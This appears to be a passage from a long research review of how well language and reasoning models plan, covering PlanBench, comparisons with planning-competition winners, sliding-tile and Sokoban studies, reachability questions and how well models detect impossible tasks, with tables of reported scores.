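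This fits the common complaint that AI itineraries are exhausting, but a fault that appears in 99% of plans may partly reflect a strict standard. The simulated travelers' average ratings also barely varied across the 18 models, all falling between 0.48 and 0.52, while feasibility scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.88. Either the models are about equally bad at planning a pleasant trip, or the simulated ratings don't capture the differences between them. Chen, Chen and colleagues checked some of the ratings with human experts, but say tests with real travelers are still needed.

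A few lines of code can catch some errors in a travel plan, even though code can't establish that a family will enjoy the trip. In an example from *TravelEval* (2026), a Gemini model's plan listed a total cost of 2,930 yuan, just under the limit of 3,000. The items in the plan added up to 5,420 yuan, and the flights alone cost 4,000.

Trip+ also lets the model ask the traveler questions. At each turn, the model has to decide whether to write a plan, ask a question or explain that the request is impossible. In conversations about unclear or conflicting requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response 77% of the time at the turn that called for a question. It often failed to work the traveler's answer into the plan, and its final score for fulfilling the request was 0.72. The traveler's answers provide some of the feedback that the evaluator provided in Mind Evolution, though a person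 won't give feedback on as many as 800 drafts.

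## How far have reasoning models raised planning scores since 2024?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Kambhampati's group soon ran it on PlanBench, and it solved 587 of the 600 Blocksworld tasks. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1, had solved 376. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving about as many competition tasks as the best classical planners, including block-stacking problems far larger than PlanBench's.

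### o1 on PlanBench

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper version. It also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Tasks | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (600) | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Blocksworld with random names (600) | 37.3% | 3.5% |
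| Logistics (200) | 94% | not tested |
| Logistics with random names (200) | 52% | not tested |
| Larger Blocksworld tasks (110) | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The scores with random names are the strongest evidence of progress. Earlier models had solved almost none of these versions, and o1-preview can't have seen them in its training data because the names were new for this study. The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% may not come from the names alone, because the prompts with random names also used PDDL instead of English.

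The 110 larger Blocksworld tasks have 6 to 20 blocks and need at least 20 steps. Of these, o1-preview solved 26, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. The two-step rule solves all of them, so o1-preview either didn't use the rule or couldn't follow it reliably over that many steps.

o1-preview also had trouble recognising impossible tasks. The researchers made 100 ordinary Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a requirement to each. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible, but returned an empty plan for 19 and a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly classified 11.5% of the solvable ones as impossible.

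The gains were expensive at first, with a hundred tasks costing $42.12 on o1-preview and $1.80 on GPT-4. o1-preview was also slow, averaging 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task and 111 seconds on one with random names. Fast Downward solved every Blocksworld and Logistics task in the standard sets in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. The price of reasoning models soon fell. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 solved 97% of the Blocksworld tasks and 42.6% of the Mystery tasks for $2.07 per hundred.

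The group also ran o1-preview in its LLM-Modulo loop, where a sound checker returns the errors in each plan. On the larger Blocksworld tasks, the score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, at about $1.27 per task. Seven independent tries at 23.6% each would have solved only about 85%, so the model apparently used the feedback to correct its plans. On Sokoban, the loop raised the score from 12.7% to 43.6%. Independent tries would have reached 61%, which suggests that the model could not solve some of those puzzles.

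### Against the winners of a planning competition

The tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison are much harder than PlanBench's. The comparison uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and task files in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the answers. The researchers compared the models with three classical planners: the popular baseline LAMA, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had won different tracks of the 2023 competition. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

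This table shows how many tasks Scorpion Maidu and two of the models solved, out of 45 in each domain. Random names don't change Scorpion Maidu's scores.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
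| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers to their floors in a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples and images) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
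| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **152** | **231** |

DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA 204. Among the other language models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek R1 157. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, solved 20 with the original names and none with random ones. The study used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so OpenAI's models went from 20 tasks to 205 in about four months.

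Gemini's lead over the planners is small and depends on the choice of domains. It comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. The three classical planners would have solved 253 tasks if the best one had been used in each domain. Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu on Rovers and about two-thirds as many on Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

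The optimization a plan carries also depends heavily on the baseline. For an executor whose only alternative is GPT-4.1, switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro makes a valid plan 12 times as likely, a gain of 3.6 bits. An executor who already has Scorpion Maidu gains less than 0.1 bits overall, though almost one bit on Childsnack.

Even so, GPT-5 wrote a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps. To have even a 50% chance of completing a plan that long without a mistake, a model needs to get each step right 99.96% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Lift plans are repetitive, which makes that accuracy easier to reach, but GPT-4 often failed at plans of fewer than ten steps.

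However, long plans don't always require clever search. Gemini's reasoning text on Blocksworld shows that it often used the two-step rule, which an informed executor could follow without Gemini's help. The score does show that Gemini can apply the rule to far more blocks than o1-preview could.

Classical planners still need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the study, spoke in June at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the field's main conference. He said that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, and recommended having it write parts of a planner instead.

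### Valid plans and shortest plans

The competition study accepted any valid plan, however long. In April 2026, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also examined plan length. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks whose shortest plans are easy to calculate.

In one of the simplest, 50 blocks stand in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks stand on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Each of these ten has to go to the table, which takes two actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. When the goal is a tower of several blocks, the general formula is

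shortest length = 2 × (number of blocks in the way) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

The prompt lists in scrambled order which block is on which, so the model has to work out the towers before it can find the blocks in the way.

The researchers made the tasks harder in four different ways. The appendix gives these results:

| What grows | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Solved by LAMA |
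|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini's successes include a shortest possible plan of 766 steps for a task with 104 goal blocks, and one of 788 steps for a task with 144.

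The table, however, doesn't seem to support the abstract's claim that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". Gemini produced a valid plan for 61 of the 174 tasks (35%) and a shortest plan for 43 (25%). The abstract's description fits two of the four series, in which every valid plan was also a shortest one. But in the series with one goal block per tower, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, one of them by 70%. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both series with growing numbers of towers, but the appendix figures give 33% and 36%.

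Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's limit as a sudden change from perfect plans to complete failure. When all three dimensions grew together, Gemini solved nearly every task up to about 540 steps and none beyond that. But not all of the 17 failures in this series were complete. Eight produced no usable plan, while five produced a plan with the right number of steps and a mistake somewhere in it. A checker that pointed out the mistake might have helped Gemini correct some of those five.

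The comparison with LAMA favors the language model because LAMA had only 60 seconds per task. The gap was much narrower in the competition study, where LAMA had 30 minutes and solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 35.

The main tasks also lack the deadlocks, described by Gupta and Nau, that make shortest plans hard to find. Each goal block stands in its own tower, so the planner can uncover it without affecting the others. Clearing the blocks above the goal blocks and then stacking the goal blocks therefore always gives the shortest plan. A planner that searches all the combinations benefits from this structure only if it detects it, as Gemini evidently did.

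With two goal blocks in each tower, the parts are no longer independent. According to Bohnet and colleagues, the shortest plan moves some goal blocks straight onto the new tower as they come free, without putting them on the table first. Gemini found a shortest plan for only 10% of these tasks, and most of its other valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than the shortest. On two of the smaller tasks, LAMA found the shortest plan and Gemini didn't.

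### The models of late 2026

Newer models show the same difference between finding a plan and finding a short one. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on four-by-four sliding puzzles, some with blocked squares. The prompt asked for the shortest complete solution, and the models had no tools and one answer per attempt. Each model made three attempts at each of 320 boards, which needed between 10 and 40 moves.

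| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The top three models made no errors in 960 attempts each. They also solved every board in a further set that needed 50 or 60 moves, but their solutions on those boards were, on average, more than twice as long as necessary.

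To be sure they knew the length of each board's shortest solution, Cheng and Ling added up how many squares each tile was from its final place. A move shifts one tile by one square, so no solution can have fewer moves than this total. They kept only boards that could be solved in exactly that many moves. This makes the test somewhat easier than ordinary sliding puzzles, many of which require moving a tile away from its final place before it can get there.

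Together with the DeepMind study, these results suggest that reasoning models find shortest plans mainly when a simple rule produces them. On sliding puzzles, the best models seem to have a reliable method for reaching the goal but don't search thoroughly for a shorter route.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine models on puzzles with no obvious rule of this kind. The model sees a picture of a railway board and adds a limited number of track pieces. All the cars then move at once and must reach the engine in the right order without colliding. The main set contains 200 puzzles for which the researchers' search program had to consider more than 100,000 choices. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of them on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts, with pictures of each failed run as feedback. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%, and none of the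 other seven models exceeded 10%.

A further 1,000 puzzles, most of them easier, allow a rough estimate, in bits, of how much the model improves on guessing. On these puzzles, 0.01% of random layouts work, compared with 66.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first attempts, a gain of 12.7 bits. But the search program solved 992 of the 1,000 within ten minutes each, so someone with the program would do better to ignore the model's first answer.

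A model that scores high on one kind of puzzle can score low on another. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about spatial properties such as enclosure, order and knots. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks in *MindTopo* and 18% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored the competition planners, averaged only 4.2% on the planning tasks.

### Why did the scores rise?

The largest jumps came with reasoning training, but researchers disagree about what this training changed. Bohnet and colleagues think the model works through the plan step by step in its reasoning text and uses the text as a memory. In the 50-block example, Gemini's reasoning lists the seven blocks above block 3 and the three above block 16, then writes out the actions in order. On tasks the model solved, its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per step,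 as one would expect if each step took a fixed amount of work.

It would also result if the model simply wrote out the plan several times, since each action takes several tokens. Running out of tokens doesn't easily explain the failures either. At 47 tokens per step, a 540-step plan takes about 25,000 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues give a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and if Gemini 3 Pro's limit was similar, it had plenty left.

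More fundamentally, the reasoning text may not mean what it appears to mean. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports on small models trained from scratch to solve problems, using examples with worked reasoning. Some models trained on correct reasoning and others on reasoning unrelated to the problem it accompanied. The second group did about as well, or better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The models trained on correct reasoning also sometimes wrote invalid reasoning followed by a correct answer. Intermediate text can therefore improve answers without accurately recording how the model reached them.

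This is a good reason not to take reasoning text at face value, but these were small models trained on a single kind of task. In QwQ-32B, the encodings of action names that built up during reasoning did contribute to the solution.

Step-by-step simulation would also help with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that language models' ability to reason about single actions, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes, is distinct from their ability to reason about which states can be reached, although modern classical planners combine the two in one search. Writing out each state helps directly with single actions but much less with showing that a goal is unreachable. This may be why o1-preview could write long correct plans and still fail to recognise most impossible tasks.

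Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning does not seem to depend on recognising familiar domains. Corrêa and colleagues examined its reasoning on tasks with random names and found that it regularly recognised four domains from their structure alone (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) but never identified the other four. If it relied on recognition, random names should have hurt it much more in the four it never identified. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

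Recall of known domains therefore can't explain most of the gain. The check isn't conclusive, though. Bohnet and colleagues point out that Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini may have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary. It may also have learned general methods from many planning problems, which would help with both new and known domains.

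Kambhampati's explanation starts with how developers train reasoning models, of which DeepSeek R1 is the best-documented early example. The model writes several answers to a question, each with its own reasoning, and a program checks only whether the final answer is right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and the reasoning that accompanied them. After many repetitions, the model answers correctly more often, even without the checker.

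Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to running the LLM-Modulo loop during training. The checker selects good answers then, instead of each time somebody uses the system, and training builds some of the checker's information about correctness into the model. They describe this as gradually "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their view, reasoning models produce better guesses, but those guesses still need checking.

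The account explains why progress has spread from short problems to longer ones, from o1-preview's trouble with 20-step plans to GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps. The checker can select correct answers only if the original model gets some right by chance, which is more likely on short problems. The account is also compatible with step-by-step simulation, because working carefully through a plan is one of the habits such training would reward.

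"Retrieval" seems the wrong word for the result, though. The early evidence for retrieval included failures on renamed tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves almost as many of those tasks as Scorpion Maidu does. If that counts as retrieval, the term no longer implies that a model will fail on new problems.

The role of checkers in this account matters more for the ceiling argument. If training builds a checker's knowledge into the model, a low score in a domain where programs can check plans may show only that nobody has trained a model on it yet. In domains without a good checker, progress would depend on how well skills learned elsewhere carry over. Success at stacking blocks and running lifts doesn't settle that question, because both have perfect checkers that take little compute to run.

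## Where do reasoning models still fail at planning?

GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem, but a smaller version of it often failed to push one box down a straight corridor when that took more than about 25 moves. Researchers have reported several such failures, with different causes. Some come from models that were small, old or had too little room to reason, and newer models have passed similar tests. Others involve skills that a powerful plan would need.

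### Long but simple sequences

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Sokoban in its simplest form, a corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The only correct plan is to keep moving toward the goal until the box reaches it. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and each model attempted every corridor eight times in each of four orientations.

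The test covered three reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and a version of GPT-5. The paper lists GPT-5 in its methods but GPT-5-mini in its results. All three did best on short corridors, got worse quickly beyond about 25 moves, and failed almost completely on the longest ones.

Monti and colleagues suggest that small errors compound. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, whatever happened before, and never corrects one. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and a whole plan of L steps with probability

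(1 − e)^L

This equals one half when L is about 0.69 ÷ e, which is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Errors per step | Success at 25 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 500 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

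People often cite this formula as a reason why language models can't handle long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it also means small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can handle. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable tasks ten times as long.

They also tested whether the formula's assumptions hold. At each step, a model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total, which required no planning. Models without reasoning training did worse than the formula predicts, because their error rate rose as they went along. One cause was that seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. The Qwen3 reasoning models didn't have this problem.

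Sinha and colleagues then measured how many steps a model could carry out in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. But a sum is easier than most plans because its parts can be added in any order.

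A corridor of 50 squares is harder for reasoning models than their accuracy would suggest, probably because they have to count the squares. Only one direction leads towards the goal, so the model doesn't have to choose a route. But the map shows the corridor as a row of identical characters, and the model has to work out how many there are and repeat the move exactly that many times. One move too many or too few counts as a complete failure.

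A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner did the planning, but this helped only modestly. The descriptions contained syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs, but many gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle.

Counting doesn't explain all the results. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same step or thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit. That limit was probably more than enough, since correct answers grew by only about 30 to 50 tokens for each extra square. The formula also can't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 squares, which Monti and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

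An early version of the paper's abstract suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The published abstract drops this phrase and attributes the decline to a buildup of errors that the model can't undo, which fits the evidence better. *LEAD* (2026) similarly cites research that traces many failures on long tasks to carrying out the steps rather than planning them, and recommends splitting such tasks into small pieces.

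### Sliding-tile puzzles

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap, choosing which tile to move at each step, until the numbers are in order. No puzzle needs more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random puzzles, with no tools and up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

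GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% of the puzzles when the prompt contained only the rules and 30% when it also showed three examples of a simple search. GPT-5-mini never got above 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a single puzzle, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved none. Illegal moves were a common cause of failure.

Feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking a lot, raising its score to 68%. It got up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last legal position, with a description of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. But solved puzzles took 24 minutes on average, and the solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

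In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again. No model solved any puzzles this way. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt.

Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a planning failure, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. However, each request showed only the current board and the previous move, so a model couldn't see where it had been or what it had intended to do next. Even so, the models evidently weren't finding a shortest solution each time and returning its first move, because that would never lead them in circles. But a model could find a valid solution each time and still easily circle forever, if the solutions were roundabout and differed between requests.

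On Cheng and Ling's larger, four-by-four boards, the three best models solved every puzzle. The weaker models failed in a different way from the models of 2025. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 960 plans, only 16 contained an illegal move, and 142 were legal but didn't reach the goal. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 33 and 389. If GPT-5.6 Sol's failed plans were about as long as its successful ones, it made roughly one illegal move in 3,000.

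Even these weaker models now keep track of the board quite well, but they reach the goal less often on longer puzzles. When the shortest solution took 10 moves, 80% of Haiku's legal plans reached the goal, compared with only 32% at 40 moves. These results show that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models, but they don't prove that the best models can solve every sliding puzzle, because the boards were somewhat easier than ordinary ones.

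### Judging what is reachable

To solve a planning task, a model needs to find only one path to the goal, but some questions are about all possible paths. Suppose block C sits on block B, and the goal is to have A on B. Every valid plan must clear B at some point, so planning researchers call "B is clear" a landmark of this task. Other facts can never become true, such as a package arriving in a city with no roads or flights.

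In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026) ask models open-ended questions. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are allowed now or what an action changes. Others ask for a landmark or for something that can never happen. With a few exceptions, the models, including reasoning models, scored below 65%. They often failed even to identify the allowed actions.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) examines whether these questions all measure the same ability. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

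A version with two abilities fitted the models' answers best:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one term and a 10% chance on the other gets 9% of such questions right. The ability that mainly affects questions about single steps grew with model size and with written reasoning, but the one that mainly affects questions about reachability and landmarks barely changed.

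The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models in the analysis. In one experiment, the prompt included complete information about which states could be reached. In another, the model had to write and run its own program to work this out.

| Question | Reasoning alone | With the reachable states supplied | With its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a plan | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
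| Give the state after an action | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
| List the allowed actions | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Name a landmark | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The paper concludes that the model can read a list of reachable states but can't produce one. That fits the results on questions about impossible facts. But providing the list didn't help with landmarks and helped very little with impossible actions, so the model must also lack some other ability.

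The programs failed mostly because the model described the task wrongly, much as GPT-5-mini misdescribed the corridors. The program listed the states correctly on 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly.

The models also did far better when they only had to judge a suggested answer. On impossible actions, their average accuracy was 63% for yes-or-no questions and 3% for open ones. But guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the models' real advantage on them was much smaller than the gap in scores.

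The main limitation of this analysis is the choice of models. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini series. The paper acknowledges that larger models may differ.

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them and was right 99% of the time about whether the exit could be reached. It solved only 15% without reasoning, but 92% with a little. Anthropic's models did much worse, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving 4% and Opus 4.7 about 30%. But a maze has only as many states as it has squares, so a model can write them all out. It can't do that for a block-stacking problem with ten blocks, which can be arranged in almost 59 million ways.

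### Impossible goals and acting without looking

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared planning in advance with planning while acting. They used 50 tasks from five domains, including two new ones about hospital beds and computer servers. In the offline test, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online test, it could look at the current state or take an action at each turn, and an illegal action ended the attempt.

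GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had the best offline result, solving 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks. The best online result, also by GPT-4o, was 40.0%. The online test didn't force the score down, because acting before the plan is complete is never a handicap in principle.

The agents could check the current state, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. Infrequent checking can't fully explain these failures, because offline planners never check the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

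The other ten tasks were impossible. In one, the goal was a tower that would have to loop back on itself, and in another, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts.

These figures provide little evidence about reasoning models, which the researchers deliberately excluded. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, since the prompting methods they wanted to evaluate were designed for non-reasoning models.

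Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, did include reasoning models. Their 4,209 cases involve planning with tools such as web search, and a language model grades the answers, which is less reliable than a program like VAL. The table shows how often four models refused impossible requests, with 100 requests of each kind:

| Why the request was impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
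|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements contradicted each other | 80% | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Necessary information was missing | 40% | 43% | 19% | 39% |
| A necessary tool was missing | 75% | 65% | 16% | 30% |
| The model couldn't see a necessary image | 89% | 16% | 53% | 64% |

GPT-4o, the only one of the four models without reasoning training, did about as well as GPT-5 on contradictions and missing information. Reasoning training therefore doesn't seem to reliably teach models when to refuse.

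The travel-planning agents in TREK did much better, and GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of impossible trips. It is a newer model, but the tasks also differ. If no flight connects two cities, a flight search returns no results, whereas a model in a block-stacking task gets no such signal and has to rule out every possible plan. Missing information is also easy to overlook, because a model can guess and continue.

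Some reasoning models are now nearly as accurate on whole plans as on single steps. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got 57.6% of next steps right but only 19.5% of whole plans, while GPT-5 got 77.4% of next steps and 74.5% of whole plans. But the next-step test supplied a record of earlier actions and their results, so it didn't measure whether a model would have gathered that information on its own.

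### Unfamiliar names

Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the action and fact names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless words.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved by Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

Overall, the number of tasks solved fell from 27 to 16. With only 40 tasks, the small rise at the end is not meaningful. The model never refused a task, and its extra failures were illegal or badly formed actions.

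The experiment used a 2024 model without reasoning training and allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer. QwQ-32B needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve similar tasks, so the token limit may explain part of the decline.

Stronger reasoning models lose much less performance when names are replaced with random ones. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer competition tasks under this change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Pro maintained its performance when they turned Blocksworld into an abstract puzzle about graphs.

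### Distractions and distant consequences

Standard planning tests list only the actions that belong to the task. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that sounded relevant but weren't. GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.2% to 69.9%. Both models handled the distractions much better when they only had to choose the next step. A complete plan requires many tool choices, and one bad choice can spoil it. Real projects offer far more than ten irrelevant options, so this weakness could be worse outside the test.

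Some choices are hard because their effects appear only much later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collects about 1,000 such choices from long tasks and asks models to pick the better option. On average, models were less accurate when the consequences were further ahead.

Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest barely changed accuracy: by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned at greatest length about the choices they most often got wrong, so they may have noticed that these were difficult. The paper suggests that the deciding evidence appears only in the later work. If so, models would need experience with similar projects or a way to try things out, and longer reasoning would add little.

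### Which failures limit a plan's optimization?

Compounding errors make long plans unreliable but remove few bits. If every step is a choice between two options, only one sequence works, and the baseline is choosing at random, each correct choice adds 1 bit. A 1% error rate multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 at every step, which removes 0.0145 bits per step. A 100-step plan would still carry about 98.5 bits, even though it works only 37% of the time. That failure rate matters a great deal to somebody who has one attempt, but it does little to limit the optimization a plan can carry. A corridor plan carries no bits, so errors can't remove any.

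A model that fails to recognise an impossible goal wastes time and is less useful for deciding which of several goals to pursue. The failure doesn't lower the optimization in its plan, because the chance of success is zero with or without the plan.

Unfamiliar names reduced Qwen 2.5-72B's planning performance by about 0.75 bits in Debnath and colleagues' experiment. By the same calculation, random names reduced GPT-5's performance on the competition tasks by about 0.4 bits and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than 0.1. This matters less in most real projects, which use ordinary words. Acting without looking is a serious problem if the same model plans and acts, but less so if a separate executor can see what is happening and report back.

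Poor judgment about what is reachable is more likely to limit a plan. A planner that can identify landmarks, the conditions every solution must meet at some point, can ignore most alternatives, as LAMA does. Without landmarks, a model needs a simple rule or has to try many paths. An executor can use a classical planner instead, but only if the task has a complete formal description.

Of models' planning weaknesses, trouble judging distant consequences most directly limits how much optimization their plans can carry. The bits of optimization in a long plan come from choosing options that turn out well, so a model that can't tell good options from bad ones adds little where help is most valuable. The evidence for this weakness is still thin, and the test of extra reasoning covered only two models from one developer.

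The strongest models of late 2026 have overcome some but not all of these problems. They solve sliding puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve, but GPT-6.1 Sol failed most of the hard railway puzzles, where no simple rule gives the answer. On the easy planning tasks in *MindTopo*, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. Neither the corridor test nor the reachability analysis included any of these models, so it is unclear whether they share the weaknesses found there.

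## Do planning scores limit what a whole system can do?

GPT-5.6 Sol never found a shortest solution in 960 attempts at sliding puzzles. Yet in October 2026, researchers reported that the same model had written the key part of a search program for each of 13 other kinds of planning task, and that every plan these programs return is as short as possible.

The ceiling argument assumes that tests show how much planning skill language models have. Most planning tests require a complete plan in one answer, without tools. A larger system can instead have the model write a program that does the planning, carry out a long job one small step at a time, or change its plan as results come in.

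### Why a score is a lower bound

A score measures what a model did with one prompt, one token limit and one set of tools. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may be due to the setup. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had several models write plans for four sets of PlanBench tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77%. The gap more likely comes from the settings, such as how much each model reasoned before answering, than from GPT-5.4 being the worse planner.

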